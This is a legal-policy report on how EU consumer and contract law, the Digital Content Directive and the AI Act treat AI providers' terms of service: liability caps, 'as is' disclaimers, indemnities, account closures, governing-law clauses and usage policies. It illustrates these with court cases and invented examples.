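"Good faith" and "significant imbalance" are vague, and the Court of Justice made them more precise in *Aziz* (2013). Mohamed Aziz had borrowed €138,000 from a Spanish bank against his home. The contract let the bank demand the whole loan after one missed instalment, charge 18.75% interest on late payments and calculate the debt itself. He fell behind and lost the home, because Spanish law gave him no way to raise the unfairness of the terms during the repossession. The Court of Justice held that a judge examining the contract had to be able to halt a repossession. It also explained how to apply the test in Article 3(1):

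- To find an imbalance, the court compares the consumer's position under the term with the position national law would give her without it.
- To assess good faith, it considers whether a company dealing fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume that she would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

The good-faith test is sensible because it doesn't depend on consumers having read the terms, which few people do. The court considers whether Ana would have accepted Carewell's liability cap if someone had explained it and she had been free to refuse. It can't rely on her actual opinion of the cap, because she had none until Leo was in hospital.

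Carewell could reply that she would have accepted the cap in return for a cheaper app, which is plausible for trivial mistakes. But in the earlier dosing example, a database check costing 2 cents per question prevented 50 cents of expected harm. A parent who understood this would rather pay the extra 2 cents than accept a cap that removed the company's financial reason to install the check.

In *Kásler* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the plain-language duty requires more than grammatical clarity, and that a consumer must be able to work out the economic consequences of a term. A Hungarian couple had taken out a loan linked to the Swiss franc. Their bank used the franc's buying rate to calculate how much they owed and its higher selling rate to calculate the repayments. The clause was easy to read, but few borrowers would have realised that the difference cost them money. "Heron offers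 its answers as is" passes a readability formula, but it probably fails the Court's test, because few parents could tell from it who pays for an overdose.

### The terms on the Directive's list

The annex lists 17 kinds of terms that may be unfair. These are the ones that matter most for AI services:

| Point | Type of term | AI clause it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Limits liability for a consumer's death or injury | Liability caps, waivers of negligence |
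| (b) | Inappropriately limits the consumer's rights when the service performs badly | "As is" disclaimers |
| (e) | Makes a consumer who breaks the contract pay a disproportionate sum | Indemnities |
| (f), (g) | Lets only the company end the contract at its discretion, or end it without reasonable notice or serious grounds | Account closures |
| (i) | Binds the consumer to terms she had no real opportunity to see beforehand | Rules in linked documents |
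| (j), (k) | Lets the company change the terms or the service without a valid reason | Modification clauses |
| (m) | Lets the company decide whether its service meets the contract, or gives it the exclusive right to interpret a term | Vague usage rules |
| (q) | Hinders legal action, for example through compulsory arbitration | Arbitration clauses, class-action waivers |

The list is only a guide, so a listed term may be fair and an unlisted one unfair. Some countries ban certain terms outright. The European Commission's *Unfair contract terms directive* web page has a table of the stricter national rules that governments have reported, but describes it as only a rough indication of national law.

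### Why courts don't repair unfair terms

In *Océano* (2000), two Spanish companies sued customers in a Barcelona court over unpaid instalments for encyclopaedias. None of the customers lived in Barcelona, but the contracts sent all disputes there because the sellers had their main offices in the city. The judge asked whether he could reject the clause without waiting for the customers to object. The Court of Justice held that he could, because people often don't know their rights, and a lawyer may cost more than the sum at stake. Later rulings turned this power into a duty when the court has the necessary information.

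The parents in *Garcia v. Roblox* might have done better under this rule. The American judge declined to look for unfair clauses that their lawyers had not cited, which an EU judge would have had to do. National courts in the EU don't always follow the rule, however. Chambers and Partners' *Final means final except when it doesn't* describes an Italian property dispute in which courts reduced a penalty in 2009 and again in 2018 without considering whether the clause was unfair under the Directive.

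In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the Court of Justice held that judges must drop an unfair term rather than reduce the penalty it imposes. A Spanish court had cut a car loan's interest rate for late payments from 29% to 19%. The Court of Justice reasoned that companies would have little reason to avoid harsh clauses if the worst outcome were a reasonable one. *Kásler* added an exception that lets a court replace the term with a default rule from national law if the contract would otherwise collapse and the collapse would hurt the consumer. A chatbot contract works without a liability cap, so the exception would rarely help an AI provider.

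NOVA Consumer Lab describes two rulings from autumn 2026 that confirm this approach. Romanian courts must disregard unfair penalties in phone contracts altogether, and a German heating supplier could not replace its own void price clause with a better one for the future.

In an invented example, Heron's AI agent makes a tax error that costs 100 users €20,000 each. The terms cap liability at €100 per user, when a cap of €10,000 would have been fair. Only five users sue, while the other 95 believe the cap is binding and accept €100 each.

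| Heron's terms and the court's response | Total that Heron pays |
|---|---|
| A fair €10,000 cap from the start | €1,000,000 |
| A €100 cap, which the court raises to €10,000 | €59,500 |
| A €100 cap, which the court removes | €109,500 |

Heron pays nearly twice as much when a court removes the cap as it would if the court rewrote it. But Heron still saves almost €900,000 by using an unfair clause, because 95 users never challenge it. Individual lawsuits can't eliminate that saving, even if judges are generous to the users who sue.

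The Directive therefore also requires countries to let consumer organisations or public authorities challenge standard terms before anyone has suffered a loss. For some cross-border infringements, countries must set the maximum fine at 4% or more of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If Heron's turnover there were €500 million, the maximum would be at least €20 million, well above its savings. However, countries may limit fines to terms that national law always forbids and to companies that keep using a term after a final ruling against the term.

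### What happened to social networks

The closest precedents come from social networks, which also offer free accounts on terms nobody negotiates. The French consumer association UFC-Que Choisir sued Twitter, Google and Facebook in Paris. Between August 2018 and April 2019, the court found more than 250 clauses unfair or unlawful in Twitter's terms, 209 in Google's and 430 in Facebook's. The clauses covered data protection and copyright as well as liability, and the counts are high partly because the court examined successive versions of each document. In the Twitter case, the court held that consumer law applied even though the service was free, because the company made money from its users' data.

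These rulings are encouraging for users, but they came roughly five years after UFC-Que Choisir first challenged the companies. By then the companies had rewritten much of their terms, and AI providers change their documents even faster.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave a more detailed ruling in July 2021, after Facebook had removed users' posts about migrants and restricted those users' accounts. The court accepted that Facebook could ban legal hate speech, but held its terms invalid because they did not commit it to a fair procedure. Facebook had to promise to notify users at least after removing a post and before suspending an account, give reasons, and reconsider after hearing the user's reply. The court allowed narrow exceptions to advance notice.

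### Who answers for the output?

Pandit and colleagues argue that AI terms are "potentially unfair" in several ways. They object mainly to the clause that makes users solely responsible for outputs. In their view, it shows a lack of good faith because the terms are hard to understand and give consumers no way to judge whether an answer is acceptable. They also think it creates an imbalance, since it makes users responsible for something the provider controls.

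A provider could answer that the clause only describes ordinary law. Someone who publishes a false accusation is usually responsible for it, whether she wrote it herself or copied it from a chatbot. This is a good answer for harm that depends on what the user chose to do with the output, and a fair company could reasonably assume that the user would have agreed to take responsibility for that harm.

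It fails when the problem is hidden in the output. In November 2025 a Munich court largely upheld claims against OpenAI by GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). The court held OpenAI, rather than the users, responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. This was a copyright case and the court did not review OpenAI's terms, but the test under *Aziz* is how a term compares with national law. If the law makes the provider responsible for copied lyrics, a clause that moves the cost to the user leaves her much worse off.

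A matching indemnity would be even harder to defend, because the user in the earlier example who asked for a picture of a lighthouse would not have agreed in a real negotiation to cover the provider's copyright losses.

### Supplying AI "as is"

Pandit and colleagues connect "as is" disclaimers with point (b) of the annex. They add that users can't tell when the service has fallen short, because the terms contain no measure of quality. They also object, under point (m), that the provider in effect decides whether its service is good enough. The argument under point (m) stretches the text, because declining to promise any quality is not quite the same as reserving the right to judge it.

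The provider's natural defence is that mistakes are part of what it sells, so "answers may be wrong" defines the main subject matter of the contract, which courts can't review if the wording is plain. But the Court of Justice interprets this exemption narrowly, and a disclaimer limits the user's remedies more than it describes the service. The defence is also less believable without a clear description of the service in the terms, and Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six providers clearly described the features it was supplying.

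The newer Digital Content Directive (Directive (EU) 2019/770) deals with the issue more directly. It covers contracts for apps and online services, including free ones if the consumer provides personal data that the company uses for more than running the service or complying with the law. Most chatbots are probably covered, since five of the six providers' terms explicitly allow training on what users type.

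Under this law, a digital service has to match what the company promised. It must also have the quality and performance that are normal for services of its kind and that consumers can reasonably expect, taking the company's advertising into account. A company can supply something worse only if it tells the consumer exactly which characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A general "as is" clause accepted with the rest of the terms meets neither condition. If a fault appears while the company is still supplying the service, it has to prove that the service met the standard.

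The Digital Content Directive offers Ana limited protection. Every chatbot makes mistakes, so an occasional wrong answer may be normal for services of its kind. Ana would have a better case if Heron's model confused medicine strengths far more often than its rivals did, or if Heron had advertised it as a source of medical advice. If the service did fall short, Heron would have to fix it. If Heron didn't, Ana could ask for a price reduction or end the contract, which might be worth a few euros on a €20 subscription. Whether she could claim her lost wages would depend on national law, because the Directive leaves damages to each country.

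New subscribers may also have the simpler option of cancelling. In July 2026 the Court of Justice held that a streaming platform is a digital service, because it changes constantly and tailors what it offers. NOVA Consumer Lab reports that customers therefore keep their right to cancel within 14 days, although they must pay for what they have used. A chatbot changes at least as much as a streaming platform, so the same rule should let new subscribers cancel if the answers are poor.

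### Changing the terms and the model

Two older rulings set the standard for modification clauses. In *Invitel* (2012), a Hungarian phone company had started charging customers a fee for paying by money order, without explaining in its terms how it would calculate the fee. The Court of Justice told the national court to check whether the terms set out the reasons or the method for such a change in plain language, and whether customers could end the contract. It added that if a consumer authority wins such a case, the ruling can protect everyone with the same contract, including people who took no part in the case.

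In *RWE Vertrieb* (2013), a German gas company had raised its prices four times between 2003 and 2005 under a clause that gave neither the reasons for an increase nor the method for setting it. The Court of Justice held that a letter announcing each increase doesn't normally make up for information missing from the contract. It also held that customers must be able to use their right to leave in practice, which a customer with no other gas supplier can hardly do.

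In September 2026 the Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to Vodafone's German terms, which let the company change conditions at its discretion, subject to fairness and the customer's right to leave. Vodafone argued that the EU's telecoms code allowed this. NOVA Consumer Lab explains that the code only determines what customers may do after a change, so the clause must still satisfy the Directive on unfair terms. An Austrian decision reproduced on the legal website Jusline objected to a clause because it let a company change the main obligations on both sides in almost any way, without protecting consumers from unreasonable disadvantages.

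AI providers have a stronger position when they change the contract's wording than when they change the model. Point (j) of the annex doesn't prevent a company from altering an open-ended contract if it gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. All six providers gave 30 days' notice, which probably satisfies this exception, but the new terms must still be fair.

The exception doesn't cover point (k), which concerns changes to the service. All six could make such changes without notice, and Pandit and colleagues argue that this is potentially unfair unless the changes benefit consumers. Providers would answer that they need to fix security flaws and block dangerous uses at once, and that announcing a flaw 30 days before fixing it would be reckless.

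That is a convincing reason to let a company patch a flaw immediately, but a weak one for letting it change anything it likes. The Digital Content Directive separates the two cases fairly well. Its restrictions don't apply to changes needed to keep the service up to standard. For any other change to a continuing service, the contract must contain a valid reason, and the company must inform the consumer clearly and charge her nothing extra. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the company must give her reasonable advance notice, and she can leave free of charge within 30 days unless it lets her keep the old version at the same standard.

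Suppose Heron replaces its model with one that is cheaper to run but confuses medicine strengths twice as often. Heron would have to warn its users or keep the old model available, but it could immediately block a prompt that produces instructions for poison. However, users would have to discover the new model's extra errors, and only Heron has enough data to measure them.

Providers may also blame a change on new regulation. heise online's *ECJ Strengthens Consumer Rights* describes a telecoms case in which Magyar Telekom argued that customers could not leave free of charge because EU law had forced it to change their contracts. The Court of Justice disagreed and interpreted the exception for legally required changes narrowly. That exception is part of telecoms law, but courts could be just as sceptical of an AI company that cites the AI Act when it removes a feature.

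### Losing the account

All six providers' terms left unclear which breaches would lead to a user losing her account. Four of the six offered some human involvement in the decision. The German Facebook ruling suggests that human involvement is not enough unless the user also gets reasons and a chance to reply.

A provider could object that a chatbot is not a public forum. The German court gave weight to users' freedom of expression, and a person who loses access to Claude can still speak publicly elsewhere. AI providers also have stronger reasons to act quickly, since someone planning a poisoning shouldn't get a warning and two weeks to reply. The Directive allows for this by letting a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice if it has serious grounds.

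These points justify suspending an account before hearing the user's side, but not refusing to hear it at all. A novelist whose questions about poison triggered a filter may lose years of saved work, and she can only correct the mistake if she knows what she supposedly did.

Courts also object to terms that let only the company end a contract early. In May 2026, a German appeal court reviewed a telecoms clause that gave the provider this right but held the customer to the minimum term (OLG Bamberg, 2026). Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Telefónica* (2026), a press release on what appears to be the same case, reports that the court banned the clause, which let the company cancel on one month's notice. An AI provider that sells annual subscriptions should therefore be careful about reserving a right to cancel at any time, even if it refunds the unused months.

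### Liability caps and "to the extent permitted by law"

A cap that applies to a consumer's injuries is the easiest to challenge, because it is the first item in the annex. New products also fall under EU product liability law, which overrides such caps. It is less clear whether a cap on financial losses is unfair. A court would compare the cap with national law and might accept a moderate limit on a free service, especially for losses the provider could not have foreseen. A €100 limit that also covered gross negligence would be much harder to defend.

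Providers often try to protect such clauses by adding that they apply only "to the extent permitted by law". Pandit and colleagues found such wording in most of the terms. Anthropic told users that they "may have legal rights", and DeepSeek and Mistral stated generally that their terms did not affect consumer rights. Taken literally, a clause with this addition can never break the law, because it applies only as far as the law allows.

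Providers have an honest reason to use the phrase. They may serve all 27 EU countries, whose liability rules differ, and explaining them all in full would make the terms even longer. The phrase also does less harm than an unqualified exclusion, since users can at least see from it that some rights survive.

But it leaves the consumer to find out which ones. Ana would have to know the law on personal injury to discover that the cap doesn't apply to her injury, and people tend to believe that contracts bind them. German courts have long refused to let this kind of addition save an invalid clause in standard terms, because it makes the clause unclear. Allowing it would also undermine the rule in *Banco Español*, since a company could write the harshest possible clause and leave the court to reduce it to what the law permits.

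A provider could avoid most of this problem by writing a version for EU consumers that begins, "This limit does not apply if our service injures you," which is more useful than a general reference to the law.

### Which country's law and courts?

In *VKI v Amazon* (2016), an Austrian consumer association challenged a clause that applied Luxembourg law to Amazon's sales to Austrians. A company can choose the governing law in its terms, but consumers usually keep the mandatory protections of the country where they live if the company directs its business there. The Court of Justice held that the clause was unfair if it gave customers the false impression that only Luxembourg law applied.

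DeepSeek's terms were much worse. They applied only Chinese law, wherever the user lived, and required her to bring disputes in China. Pandit and colleagues call this clearly unfair, and they are almost certainly right. The Directive specifically prevents a company from removing its protection by choosing the law of a non-EU country when the contract has a close connection with the EU. A user who won her case could still have trouble enforcing the judgment against a company in China.

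Mistral's terms sent disputes to France. Under EU rules on jurisdiction, a consumer can normally sue at home if the company directs its business to her country, and the company has to sue her there. *Océano* also weighs against a clause that makes her travel to the company's city. Pandit and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken when they write that EU law lets Mistral use the French courts for all EU consumers.

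In a December 2025 case involving an Austrian bank and a customer living in Italy, the Court of Justice held that a customer doesn't gain the protection of his home country's law if the company starts targeting that country only after he has made the contract, according to NOVA Consumer Lab. A user who joined a foreign AI service before it targeted her country could also lack that protection, at least until she accepts a new contract.

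### What consumer bodies have done about AI

In June 2023, consumer associations in 13 EU countries asked their national authorities to investigate the risks of generative AI, Agence Europe reported in *Consumer associations in 13 EU countries call on their authorities*.

The clearest results so far come from Italy, where the competition and consumer authority (AGCM) investigated Mistral, DeepSeek and the Turkish company behind the chatbot Nova AI. The AGCM applied the law on unfair commercial practices, which covers how companies treat and inform consumers, so it did not decide whether any contract term was unfair.

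In its defence, Mistral argued that everyone knows AI systems make things up, that its help centre had a page on the subject, and that a pop-up led users to its terms when they first opened the service. It also argued that the lack of an Italian version showed it had not specifically intended to make contracts with Italian consumers. The pop-up argument is unpersuasive given the evidence on how people use pop-ups and terms, and accepting the language argument would reward a company for giving foreign users terms they can't read.

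The AGCM closed all three cases in April 2026 after the companies made binding commitments, Reuters reported. They agreed to explain the risk of false answers better on their websites and apps and to add permanent disclaimers to their chatbots. DeepSeek also promised to invest in technology to reduce false answers.

A permanent notice beside the chat is better than a clause few users read, but the commitments Reuters describes don't settle who pays when someone relies on a false answer. A consumer association could ask a court to decide that now, without waiting for a victim, by challenging the liability clauses.

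## What changes when the customer is a business?

A firm that buys an AI model usually accepts standard terms, as a consumer does, but it takes on more duties and has less legal protection. The EU's unfairness test covers only consumer contracts, so Ana could use it against Carewell, but Carewell could not use it against Heron. Carewell may therefore have to compensate its customers for the model's mistakes and recover very little from the model's developer. That is often reasonable when the firm is large or could have caught the mistake itself, but it is much harder to defend when a small firm has to pay for a fault hidden inside the model.

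### One wrong answer about refunds

Suppose Carewell adds a customer-service bot to its website, again built on Heron's model, and pays Heron $500 a month for it. Carewell refunds its $150 annual plan only within 14 days. The bot tells Ana that she can get her money back at any time in the first six months, and she buys the plan for that reason. Another 399 customers get the same answer. If all 400 ask for refunds after the 14 days and Carewell has to pay, the mistake will cost it $60,000.

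Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* pass duties down such a chain. The customer and its users must follow Anthropic's usage policy. The customer must judge whether the outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them. It must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements without independently checking them. Ana has no contract with the provider, so these rules reach her only through Carewell. xAI's business terms state explicitly that the agreement creates no direct contract with end users and that the customer stays responsible for them.

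The table compares Anthropic's terms, as they stood in November 2026, with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | The customer decides whether they suit its use and need human review | The customer is solely responsible for judging their accuracy |
| Claims the customer must cover | Those related to its inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's rules | Those related to its own app, its content or uses that break the agreement |
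| Cap on each side's liability | Fees from the last 12 months | Fees from the last 12 months |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |

OpenAI replaced its agreement in January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the new version, which still excludes indirect damages for both sides.

Some of these duties suit the firm well. Carewell knows its refund policy and Heron doesn't, so Carewell could test the bot with 200 refund questions before launch, or make it link to the policy instead of describing it. But those tests only cover the model in use at the time. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to tell customers about an update only if it materially reduced what the service could do, and customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave. A term like that might not require notice of a new model that is better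 overall but worse at refund questions.

The warning to users is less suitable when the customer is a business, because only Carewell can tell Ana what its refund policy is. She could check a claim about history in an encyclopedia.

If Heron's terms resemble Anthropic's, Carewell can recover at most $6,000 of its $60,000 loss. It may well get nothing, because Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and excludes liability for lost revenue.

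The cap protects both companies, but it doesn't apply to indemnities. Suppose Leo wins $500,000 from Heron for his overdose. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Carewell would have to reimburse Heron in full because the claim concerns Carewell's app. Carewell's claim against Heron for supplying a faulty model would still be limited to a year's fees. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but it covers claims "related to" users' inputs. Ana's question about the dose was an input, so a provider could argue that this clause covers a claim about the answer.

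### The promise that providers do make

Business customers get one valuable promise that consumers rarely get. Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that their authorised use of the service, or the resulting outputs, infringed someone's intellectual property, including claims about the data Anthropic used for training. OpenAI makes a similar promise to API and enterprise customers. Its 2025 agreement put no cap on this cover for outputs and, unusually for a provider's terms, barred OpenAI from materially reducing it without the customer's written consent.

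The promise has important exclusions. Both companies exclude some trademark claims and cases in which the customer should have known it was infringing. Anthropic also excludes claims over patented inventions in an output. Under its service terms, OpenAI withdraws the cover if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features, and it doesn't cover test versions of its services.

The exclusion for combining outputs with other companies' products could be the most important, because almost every business app combines them. Anthropic excludes a claim only "to the extent" that it arises from the combination. OpenAI's wording has no such limit, so on a literal reading Carewell could lose its cover just by displaying an answer in its own app. A court might reject that reading because it leaves so little of the promise, but a small firm would have to pay a lawyer to find out.

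Providers have good reasons not to make the same promise about injuries and financial losses. A copyright claim often concerns the model's training, which the customer can't inspect. A ruling could affect the provider's whole business, so the provider also has a reason to run the defence itself, as both companies' terms allow. Other losses depend more on how the customer uses the model. If Heron covered all of them for the same fee, firms with the riskiest uses would gain the most, and Carewell would have less reason to test its bot. One fault could also affect many firms at once. If 10,000 of them lost $60,000 each, Heron would owe $600 million.

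These are reasons to limit such a promise, but they don't explain why providers offer almost nothing. The copyright promises already deal with careless customers through exclusions. Heron could similarly cover dosing errors up to $1 million for customers that ran an agreed set of tests and kept a pharmacist involved. Providers probably offer so little partly because business buyers worried and asked about copyright lawsuits, while few made an injury indemnity a condition of buying.

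### What a firm cannot pass on

Carewell might try to use its own terms to make Ana responsible for checking the bot's answers, as Heron did with Carewell. Air Canada tried something similar in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on an airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied on time, but the airline refused the discount.

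Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

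On this reasoning, Carewell would lose to Ana, although the terms she accepted might still make a difference. Air Canada also relied on its contract, but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a clear disclaimer would have worked. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described the case as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

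Still, the tribunal's main point is convincing. A company that puts a bot on its website to answer questions about its own policies can't reasonably expect customers to distrust the answers. If Carewell's terms stated that the bot's answers never bind the company, Ana would have to ignore the tool Carewell gave her, and a European court might well find the clause unfair. Carewell would then be liable to its customers under rules it can't contract out of, and its claim against Heron would still depend on the non-negotiable terms of their contract.

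### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The AI Act divides safety duties between companies, but most of this division applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A refund bot is not normally high-risk. The main duty for such a bot is to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

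Carewell's dosing app could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The Act would then treat Carewell as the "provider" because it sells the finished system under its own name, although Heron is the provider in the sense used elsewhere in this report. A company that uses the system in its work is a "deployer". If a clinic used the app, the duties would fall roughly like this:

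| Company | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | Component supplier | Agree in writing what information, technical access and help Carewell will get |
| Carewell | Provider of the high-risk system | Manage risks, test and document the system, and have it assessed |
| Clinic | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents |

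Article 26 sets out the clinic's duties, and Article 25(4) requires the written agreement. These rules come much closer than the usual terms of service to dividing responsibility by control, since each company has to do what it is in a position to do. However, CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real supply chains are more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles.

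A company's role can also change from deployer to provider of a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* explains that this happens if the company rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then help the new one. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces amendments adopted in July 2026, which specify that this help includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

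But the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppose a recruitment agency starts using Heron's general chatbot to rank job applicants. The agency takes on a provider's duties, and one sentence in Heron's terms could leave it to carry them out without Heron's help. A fair argument for this exception is that Heron shouldn't have to support a use it openly ruled out. The exception would be harder to defend if Heron banned the use in its terms while advertising its chatbot to recruiters.

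The amendments also strengthened the duties of component suppliers. Article 25(4) now names AI models, and companities that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal on both changes during the negotiations. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date for these duties at 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk areas such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26.

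The written agreement doesn't have to settle who pays for an accident. The text also doesn't require the companies to negotiate it individually, so Heron could probably offer every customer the same form. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may recommend model terms under Article 25, but they are voluntary, so Heron could ignore them and keep its $6,000 cap.

### Unfair terms between firms

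In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed going further, with an Article 28a under which unfair terms about supplying components for high-risk systems would not have bound a small firm or start-up that had to accept them. Unfair terms would have included those that excluded the supplier's liability for gross negligence or passed on fines under the Act. Anthropic's liability cap has no exception for gross negligence, so it could have been vulnerable. The final Act of 2024 left the article out. The article would not have helped with the refund bot, because it covered only high-risk systems.

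Some other laws do protect firms from standard terms:

| Law | What it covers | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 of the EU Data Act | Terms on data access and use that one firm imposes on another | Refuse to enforce unfair terms, including any exclusion of liability for gross negligence |
| German Civil Code | Standard terms between firms in general | Strike out terms that put the other firm at an unreasonable disadvantage |
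| UK Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 | Exclusions of negligence, and liability limits in one side's standard terms | Refuse to enforce unreasonable limits, and any exclusion of negligence that causes death or injury |

The Data Act would help if Heron misused Carewell's customer records, but not if the bot gave a wrong answer. It also covers only terms that the other firm tried and failed to negotiate, so a firm that just clicks "I agree" may get no protection. German law is broader, and courts there usually reject standard clauses that exclude liability for gross negligence or deprive an essential duty of effect, even between businesses.

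British courts look more closely at the two parties. In a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 1996, the computer company ICL had supplied St Albans council with faulty software that overstated the number of local taxpayers. The council set its tax too low and lost about £1.3 million, but the contract capped ICL's liability at £100,000. The courts found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance and the stronger bargaining position. Five years later, in *Watford Electronics v. Sanderson*, the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's cap because both sides were experienced businesses that had negotiated the contract.

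A small firm could make a good argument from the St Albans case, but its provider's terms may prevent it from relying on British law. Anthropic's terms put business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK under Irish law and send their disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. Courts generally respect such choices between firms, and Irish law is more permissive about liability limits in business service contracts. A German bakery with a chatbot could lose the protection of German law by accepting terms it never read. Firms in the United States have little comparable protection to lose, although the proposed AI LEAD Act would restrict waivers that AI developers impose on deployers.

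### Lawyers, insurance and choice

Providers can reply that businesses don't need a consumer's protection, because they have lawyers and insurance and can choose another supplier. They also use AI to make money. If the bot saves Carewell $80,000 a year in wages, a $60,000 mistake could be a normal cost of a decision Carewell was free to make.

How far this is true depends on the firm's size. Suppose negotiating a better contract takes a lawyer 20 hours at $300 an hour, or $6,000. The yearly fees below are invented.

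| Customer | Yearly fees, and so the cap | Legal cost compared with fees |
|---|---|---|
| Three-person shop | $600 | Ten times as much |
| Carewell | $6,000 | The same |
| Large bank | $6 million | 0.1% |

The bank can easily afford the lawyer, and Heron has a reason to listen to a valuable customer. The shop would spend the equivalent of ten years' fees on legal advice about a contract that Heron probably won't change. A fee-based cap also gives small customers very little protection, because the cost of running a bot has no fixed relation to the harm it can do. If Heron halved its prices, the shop's cap would fall to $300, but a wrong answer would cost as much as before.

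A small firm needs to check whether its general liability policy still covers its bot, because American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to these policies since January 2026. Choosing another provider doesn't remove the firm's exposure, because Anthropic and OpenAI both capped their liability at a year's fees and made customers responsible for judging the outputs. A firm could run an open-weight model on its own computers to avoid hold-up by a provider, but then it would usually have nobody to claim from when the model fails.

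The reply is therefore convincing for the bank and weak for the shop, with Carewell in between. Carewell could have tested its bot on refunds, so it can fairly bear the loss from refund errors. It could do much less about a model update that made dosing errors more common, and its lawyers and insurance would not give it access to Heron's data.

### A buyer with bargaining power

The US Department of Defense had the bargaining power that these firms lack. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department later demanded permission for any lawful use.

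Anthropic refused in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Meanwhile, OpenAI made its own agreement with the department, then revised it within days to spell out limits on domestic surveillance.

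The public dispute was mainly about the rules of use, not liability caps. Both sides had lawyers, understood the clauses and could walk away, so any agreement would have been a much more real choice than Carewell's click. The department had a serious argument that elected governments, rather than a private supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Anthropic could reply that a supplier may refuse work it considers dangerous, and that Anthropic knew better than the department how reliable the model was.

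The people the military might watch or target had no part in these negotiations. Which uses the two sides allowed mattered more for them than whether the bargaining was equal. A powerful customer can use its bargaining power to remove a safety rule as easily as to get a fairer liability cap.

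## Do usage rules in the terms prevent dangerous use?

Usage rules can prevent some harm, mainly by supporting a provider's decision to close dangerous accounts and by influencing business customers, who have a lot to lose. They do much less to deter individuals. The Pentagon knew Anthropic's usage rules well enough to dispute them, but a person who wants a chatbot's help with a crime has probably never read the rules and wouldn't obey them anyway. Courts have hardly tested usage rules, and the rules lose most of their effect once anyone can copy the model. They also don't require a provider to warn anybody about a dangerous user it has found.

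### What providers ban

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the usage policies of 30 AI developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 different prohibitions. Anthropic had 69 of them, OpenAI had 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six.

| Use | Policies that explicitly banned it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
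| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

More developers explicitly banned misinformation than child sexual abuse material, and Klyman suggests that some of them worried more about politics and their reputations than about harm. I don't find this convincing, because all 30 policies also banned illegal content, and child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere.

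Some usage rules reflect outside pressure or business interests. The Chinese companies Baidu and DeepSeek banned content "subverting state power", in line with their country's regulation. In January 2024 OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier.

The policies still differed in late 2025. Of the five providers that Davidson and colleagues compared, only Anthropic and OpenAI specifically banned developing weapons, and neither OpenAI nor xAI had a specific category of rules against sexually explicit content.

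Klyman also argues that usage policies shift responsibility to users who are poorly equipped to handle it. A rule against self-harm content, like the one OpenAI cited in the Raine case, may cover both a person who spreads such content maliciously and a vulnerable user who asks for help hurting himself.

### Does a rule deter anyone?

A rule deters people only if they know about it and fear the penalty. Few users read the terms, though most could guess that providers forbid using their products to make bombs. The usual penalty is losing the account, which is serious for a novelist with years of saved work, but a scammer on a free account can open another in a few minutes.

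Klyman doubts that usage policies change how the average person behaves, but did not measure their effect. The policies may help prevent misuse by people who mean no harm, such as a teacher who doesn't realise she shouldn't paste her pupils' medical records into a chatbot, though an on-screen warning would help her more.

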